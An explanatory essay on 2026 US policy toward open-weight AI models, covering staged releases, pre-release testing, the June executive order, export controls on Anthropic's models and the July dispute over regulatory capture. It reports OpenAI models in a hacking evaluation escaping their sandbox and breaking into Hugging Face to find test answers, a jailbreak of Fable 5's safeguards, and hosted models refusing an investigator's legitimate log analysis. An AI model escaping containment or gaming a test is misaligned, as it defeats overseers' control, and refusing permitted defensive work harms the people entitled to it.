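Meta, the best-known American supporter of open weights, published the weights of its main Llama models but later stopped treating publication as automatic and moved to a mix of open and closed releases. This change is weak evidence that the framework had worked, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model also has commercial reasons to keep it closed.

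Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, described a more gradual approach in 2026. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought it looked competitive with Chinese open models.

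In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company proposed widening access to future models in steps:

1. A limited group, such as people who defend computer networks, uses the model through a monitored service and has time to fix weaknesses.
2. The public gets monitored access, which reveals how people try to misuse the model.
3. Users fine-tune the model on the company's servers. They can adapt it to their needs, but the company can still watch for abuse and cut them off.
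4. The company publishes the weights.

Approved safety researchers could examine the model's internals before the last stage. The stages need not follow a fixed order, and a model might never reach the last one. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported.

Under the new proposal, the company keeps control of the model until the final stage, whereas each stage of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 release put a larger set of weights online. Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful addition because it offers much of what people want from open weights, and the company can still reverse it. But it does not help a hospital that cannot send patient data to anyone else, or a customer who fears that the provider will withdraw the model.

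The proposal does not yet explain what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines acknowledged this and promised a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. A rival's open release could also cut the process short, because it would make further delay less useful and might draw customers away.

### Who has adopted the tests

Thinking Machines' release of Inkling is the clearest case of another lab following OpenAI. Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling and a smaller related model after they had been changed to no longer refuse harmful requests. It cited Wallace and colleagues and credited OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test. It also had four outside organisations examine the models before release. It found that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

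But Thinking Machines appears to have used a less demanding version of the test. OpenAI tried both to remove its model's refusals and to increase its dangerous skills, while Thinking Machines described only removing refusals. Thinking Machines also compared Inkling mainly with other open-weight models and published no absolute limit like OpenAI's High threshold. If other open-weight models keep getting more capable, that comparison will become easier to pass each year.

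Researchers have also taken up the method. OpenAI's team presented *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites both that paper and the gpt-oss model card.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Zhipu, also list the paper in the bibliography of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that developers should set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. The citation shows that staff at Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, knew of OpenAI's test, but it does not show that the company runs it.

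The evidence of influence on governments is much weaker. SB 1047, which would have required developers to test for later modifications, came a year before gpt-oss. The EU published its code, which requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, the month before gpt-oss came out, so OpenAI's test can't have inspired either provision. There is no clear sign that any government has since written that test into official guidance. AISI helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, but as a research partner, not a regulator. Zhang found that official bodies in Britain and the United States had called restricting open releases one of the strongest safeguards available, but had not said what result should trigger a restriction.

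Other developers were also free to ignore OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations, although DeepSeek later ran tests without guardrails. A company that skips these evaluations can publish sooner and at lower cost, which is one reason some people want to make them compulsory.

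## Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and the federal review that followed

No American law made OpenAI test gpt-oss before publishing it. The federal government took more interest in such tests after April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Within weeks the White House was drafting an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, and President Trump signed a version on 2 June. The evidence that a lab's safety decision led to government action is at least as strong here as in any earlier case. But officials left open-weight models out of the review process they showed companies in August.

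### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had warned that AI could now outperform all but the most skilled security professionals at finding and exploiting software flaws. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Upstox, an Indian stockbroker that publishes business news, reported that about 50 organisations took part at first. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike.

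Anthropic said its own tests had uncovered thousands of severe flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers. It said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. These are the company's figures, and someone still has to fix each flaw. Even so, Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because Glasswing's partners could check reported flaws in their own software. OpenAI could only describe what people might do with GPT-2.

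The warning quickly reached senior government officials. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of banks. Anthropic later gave 150 more organisations access.

### The cancelled signing and the June order

News came out on 4 May of a possible executive order that might have several agencies test new models for safety, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Two days later, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies might have to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration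 (FDA) has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so Hassett seemed to be describing a compulsory licence.

The administration was divided. IAPP, citing a Politico report, described three camps:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, put innovation first.
- Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons.
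- Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to give the government a first look at new models voluntarily.

Trump's supporters outside the government were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement urged him to make testing mandatory.

The draft followed Bessent and Wiles's approach. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some were already flying to Washington. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks raised a concern common in the industry, that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice and let China take the lead.

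Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead, while a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

Other companies wanted the order. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it, and Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic favoured voluntary vetting. All of these companies were building advanced models that the review might cover, so none was neutral.

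Sacks had delayed the proposal by only 12 days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived it, and Trump signed it on 2 June.

The lobbying changed little between the May draft and the signed order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical. The main difference was that the May draft let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it, and the signed order cut this to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period and with keeping the review voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Sacks and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences. But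 the May draft already made the review voluntary and contained that clause, so they had either won those points earlier or were defending them.

Several reasonable arguments supported shortening the review period. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't. Neil Chilson, a policy specialist at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that companies had recently released six advanced models in three months. At that rate, the government would have been examining about six models at once under 90-day reviews, compared with two under 30-day reviews. An industry source also worried that a long exclusive review might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

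### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a three-step review.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
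2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for secrecy and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases.

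The tests are classified, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to stay just under the threshold. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the government should have reviewed a particular model. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because the clause covers "publication", officials could not use the section to require approval before a company posts open weights online. The clause limits only that section and does not change the government's powers under other laws.

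Companies face no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those that do might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

The order's defensive measures are less controversial. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures could reduce the harm from open-weight models without regulating them, because attackers can't exploit a fixed flaw, whichever model they use.

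### How much Anthropic contributed

The order came less than two months after a lab's public warning, and people on opposite sides of the dispute connect the two. WIRED reported that the order reflected growing concern in the administration about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the result, says that Mythos triggered the order. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had spent the previous ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the approach, which would put the start of that work around 21 April.

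But Mythos was not the only cause. One of Axios' sources said a related plan was under way before Mythos came out, in which the Pentagon would lead tests of AI systems before government bodies used them. For nearly two years, Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing models before release. Levi and colleagues trace the voluntary approach further back, to commitments that leading developers made to the Biden White House in 2023.

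GPT-5.5 also came out in April and was almost as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so officials would have faced much the same problem that spring even if Anthropic had never built its model. This makes it harder to say what would have happened without Anthropic.

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, officials would probably have been at least as alarmed by its abilities, but they would have had less time to respond and no working example to follow. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model most clearly influenced the order's stage with trusted partners. Testing before release was an old idea by 2026, but Anthropic had just used Glasswing to give a dangerous model first to the organisations that most needed to defend themselves. Anthropic probably brought the order forward and influenced its design, while Sacks and his allies had more influence on the length of the review.

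### The Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

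The letter relied on export-control law, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, rather than on the June order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented because it restricted people who merely used a model, and said it raised legal questions about the extent of the government's power.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Citing Reuters, Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend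 access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a general danger without giving the evidence for it.

Anthropic argued that the discovery added little risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration of an attack. This suggests that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show how dangerous Fable 5 would be if someone got past all its safeguards. Anthropic said that nobody had yet done so.

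The episode lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, a date that Digital Policy Alert also records, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research.

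### Whether candour brought control on Anthropic alone

Anthropic had publicised the danger of its own model, and when it released Fable 5, it admitted that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Three days later the government took action over a jailbreak. Commerce sent no such letter about GPT-5.5, which, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. The government could therefore appear to have punished Anthropic for its honesty, and a rival might well decide that it was safer to say less.

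But the government also pressured OpenAI, which had said less about the danger. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model widely. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July. Officials treated OpenAI more gently only in form, by asking it to wait when they had ordered Anthropic to act.

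The immediate cause of the letter was another company's research, not Anthropic's candour. Politics may also have mattered. The Pentagon had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk. It is unclear how much this hostility influenced Lutnick, but it makes the case a poor guide to how the government would treat another candid lab.

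Anthropic had itself called for giving the government the power to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to create that power with clear rules and a transparent process. It objected that the June letter had neither.

After the two episodes, commentators with quite different politics concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and the Center for American Progress later agreed. The order gave the government no licensing power, but the government had shown it could keep a closed model off the market by other means.

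Commerce could make Anthropic cut off its users because Anthropic ran the servers, and OpenAI could hold back GPT-5.6 because it still had the only copy. Neither method would work on a model whose weights had already been published.

### The August framework and open models

On 4 August officials showed companies the framework the June order had called for. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security. Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

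The White House narrowed the scope at this stage. The June order had defined covered models only by their hacking ability, so a strong enough open-weight model could have qualified.

The framework describes a fairly strict review for closed models. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

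The White House reportedly excluded U.S. open models from review because it did not want to slow innovation. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described the policy as the latest attempt to make AI safer without slowing innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, thought the administration seemed to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

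The decision also followed lobbying, including an industry letter in July. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the framework meeting. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models and sells chips to people who run them. The timing suggests a possible connection, but nobody has reported that Huang asked for the exclusion.

### Whether leaving them out made sense

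Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the exclusion appears to apply to the models that concern Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

It also leaves out the models for which testing before release is most valuable. Suppose an American company finishes a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If the company plans to sell access through its own servers, the framework provides for up to 30 days of government testing, and the company can still add safeguards later. The framework does not apply if the company plans to publish the weights, even though it will lose control of the model once they are published.

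Defenders of the framework reply that a voluntary scheme was never going to include Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that companies take part because they want the U.S. government's favor, which gives a Chinese company little reason to join.

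The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models:

- In 2025 it discussed letting American companies host them only if the hosts guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breaches.
- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to a trade blacklist, the Entity List.
- The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered advising people not to use them.

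These measures could keep Chinese models out of American companies, but they would do little to stop a criminal from running one privately.

Hoefer's reply is convincing about China but does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers. Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI all have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss that a company can test an open-weight model thoroughly before publishing it. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so including American developers would have covered only a minority of them, but it would still have created an American standard for testing weights before publication that other governments could have copied.

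Some open-weight developers were unhappy to be exempt, even though the exemption spared them some work. Nolan reported that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. However, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption might help Chinese open-weight companies.

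Outsiders have trouble judging any of this because the White House has not published the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups on the left and right wanted it released, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works.

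The exclusion may not be permanent. In *SCOOP*, published by the conservative Daily Signal on 5 August, Mitchell (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. By early December, there was no public sign that the White House had released the framework or extended it to open weights.

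### Comparing the dates with the open-weight lag

To be in time, a review that included open models would have needed to start before an open model comparable to Mythos appeared. Such a model might have appeared between August and November 2026, based on adding AISI's estimate of open models' lag in hacking, four to seven months, to the date of Anthropic's April announcement. This window is only a rough guide because AISI is cautious about using its estimate for predictions.

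| Event | Date in 2026 | Months after Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the order | 2 June | 1–2 |
| Officials show companies the framework | 4 August | 3–4 |
| CAISI assesses the open-weight GLM-5.3 | 17 September | About 5 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | 6–7 |

The estimate turned out to be reasonable. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking within about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released near the end of the window. According to The Next Web, it scored 81% on a hacking test even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

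The White House acted quickly enough to matter. The order came about two months before the window opened, and the framework was ready as it opened. If Zhipu had submitted GLM-5.3 by 18 August, a 30-day review would have ended by the date of CAISI's assessment. A 90-day review starting on the day officials presented the framework would have lasted until 2 November. The framework's limits were a bigger obstacle than time. It excluded open models, could not compel a Chinese company to take part, and gave officials no power to stop a release if the results were bad. A law without those limits would have taken longer to pass, perhaps too long.

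Reviewing closed models can still give the government more warning about open ones. If officials see a closed model a month before its first partners do, they might have five to eight months to prepare for an open equivalent instead of four to seven. Under the May draft, they might have had seven to ten months. The gain is smaller if the review merely delays the closed model, because open-weight developers keep working in the meantime.

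Defenders used some of this time. Glasswing's partners had found their 10,000 flaws by late May, more than two months before the window opened, and the Treasury's clearinghouse was due by 2 July. Once they fixed a flaw, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could no longer use it against updated software. But many users are slow to install updates, and attackers can use the model to exploit that delay. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably made later open-weight releases somewhat less dangerous by giving defenders a head start. The federal review it helped to bring about placed no conditions on those releases.

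## The July 2026 dispute over regulatory capture

The industry spent the two weeks before 4 August 2026 arguing in public about open models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning officials about powerful open weights, and critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture. On 4 August, the White House showed companies a review framework that left out open models.

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years. In the AI dispute, people mostly use the term more loosely, for safety rules that large companies can afford and that keep cheaper rivals out.

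The accusation can do damage even if it is false. Officials and other developers who think a lab's warnings are a sales tactic may ignore them or organise against the rules the lab supports.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one general comparison, at roughly 40% lower cost. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand was so high.

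Kimi K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials who favoured innovation had blocked several such plans in 2025, but that some of them had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that senior officials were debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Just Security lists other proposals, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models.

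In public, officials talked mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he defended ordinary distillation, which companies use to make smaller and cheaper models, but objected to covert, industrial-scale copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also supported open models but was ready to sanction companies that stole from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) pointed out that the alleged misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. A company could do both and still keep its own model closed.

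In July 2026, Kimi K3 was more of a commercial threat than a security threat. A joint evaluation that AISI and CAISI published on 23 July found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. This made the closed labs' motives easier to suspect, because they were warning officials about open models just as a cheap one was winning customers. But the labs were right that open models would soon be dangerous. Less than two months later, CAISI was assessing GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking.

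David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, made the accusation most bluntly, writing on 19 July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

### Who signed the open letter

Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published an open letter defending open weights on 24 July. Accounts differ on who the first signatories were. Just Security counted 179 signatory companies before OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined, while other summaries list OpenAI alongside Microsoft and Nvidia.

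The launch version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, IBM and Mistral. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic did not sign this version. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and a longer list of signatories. By 3 August, that list had passed 270 names and included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google had joined over the weekend after the launch, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

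In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) thought the two companies had reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. If so, their signatures are weak evidence of what they wanted.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but thought restrictions would make matters worse.

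They argued first from defence. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks.

They also argued that openness makes models safer because outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They compared open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and correct a fault, but nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of parameters. Still, AISI's researchers need open weights for some of their safety work, which supports the signatories' argument.

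Their remaining argument was about concentration of power. If everyone depends on a few closed models, a single breach or failure can affect many people, and a few companies control a critical technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) added that this concentration would raise the risk of regulatory capture.

The signatories asked the government to expand researchers' access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They supported rigorous evaluation but wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* noted that the letter never mentions China, although the models officials were considering restricting were Chinese.

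### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

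Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether that government published the weights was irrelevant to him, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. Misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks was his second concern, and there he thought open weights could add to the risk. He supported three measures:

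- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend).

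He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups. He also said testing would have to be global to work, and hoped self-interest would lead China to cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

Masnick was unconvinced, and complained in his headline that Anthropic wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more specific reason for doubt, writing that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless open models might soon mean little at the frontier. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that failed its test. But Anthropic had already called for the government to be able to block unsafe releases. With that power, a testing rule could stop the strongest open models without banning all open weights.

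### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's position was less clear. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a company spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work.

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had just warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Ball also called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That is a commercial objection, and some people who worry about AI safety would welcome the slowdown.

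### How a break-in became evidence for open models

A break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from 9 to 13 July gave the signatories a new example. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the challenges and broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

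Hugging Face's own AI tools helped it notice the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. They first sent the logs to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attack data or exposed credentials left the company.

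Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The episode was embarrassing for both leading labs because OpenAI's models had carried out the attack and Anthropic's had refused to do much of the investigation. A free Chinese model had done it instead. Willison thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making it harder for people to secure software. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models as tools for defence.

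But Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS, which trains security staff, gave the same advice.

A closed lab can also approve trusted defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the break-in. If Hugging Face had been approved before the break-in, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. A small organisation might never get approval.

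GLM-5.2 was well behind the models that carried out the attack, but good enough to analyse the logs. Defenders may therefore get much of this benefit from open models that are several months behind the frontier.

The incident also supports the other side, because it shows what strong models can do when someone reduces their safeguards, which anyone can do with an open model. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals helped Hugging Face investigate an attack, but it would also help a criminal carry one out.

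### Whether wide access helps defenders more

Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Which side benefits more probably differs between cybersecurity and biology.

In cybersecurity, defenders can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. A company can use an open model to search its own software for flaws before criminals do, without asking a lab for permission. Project Glasswing showed how many flaws such searches can find, though it used a closed model. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many hospitals and small utilities are slow to install updates. OpenAI's models found ways into real systems without seeing the source code, so keeping code private offers less protection than it used to.

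Open models probably help well-staffed defenders a great deal but put slower organisations at risk, especially in the first months after a big jump in the models' ability. That favours delaying the release of the weights over restricting it permanently.

The letter's argument about defenders mentions only cybersecurity and would be hard to extend to biology. Amodei worried that capable models might let people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. AI might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

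Attackers face practical obstacles too. Even OpenAI's modified gpt-oss was worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Nobody can be sure how quickly newer models will overcome this weakness, which is a good reason to test them, as Amodei proposed. Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out American policy options for this risk, most of them conditional on the government first finding it unacceptable.

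Limits on biology would also affect ordinary users less, because few of them need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Limits on hacking, however, could make a model worse at programming. The case for restricting open weights is therefore stronger in biology, even though most of the July dispute was about hacking.

### Who would bear the cost

The capture claim is easier to judge one proposal at a time, because some would cost the leading closed labs much more than others.

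| Proposal | Burden on rivals | Burden on leading closed labs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American use of Chinese open models | Chinese developers lose customers | Almost none, and they may gain customers |
| Chip controls on China | Chinese developers have less computing power | Almost none |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy closed models face penalties | Some effort to detect copying |
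| Mandatory tests for all capable models | Open-weight developers must consider tampered copies | Modest, because they already run many tests |
| Compulsory open weights for public models | Little for those who already publish | Loss of exclusive control over their main products |

The accusation of capture would best fit the ban, which Amodei opposed. But the measures he supported would still fall mainly on rivals. Chip controls would hurt Chinese developers and Nvidia, one of the letter's main backers. Action against distillation could affect innocent companies because, as Brookings pointed out, legitimate use of a model is hard to distinguish from large-scale copying. Brookings also doubted that distillation alone could explain how close Kimi K3 had come to the best American models.

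Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but an open-weight developer would have more to prove, since anyone could modify its model after release. The extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

The last proposal in the table is from *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Gold, a software engineer, replied that he believed Amodei was sincere, and challenged him to support a law that would go against Anthropic's interests. The law would require any company offering a model to the public to publish the model's weights, so Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it came out. Gold thought this would slow AI development. But the challenge is a poor test of sincerity,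 because someone who sincerely believed that open weights were dangerous would also refuse.

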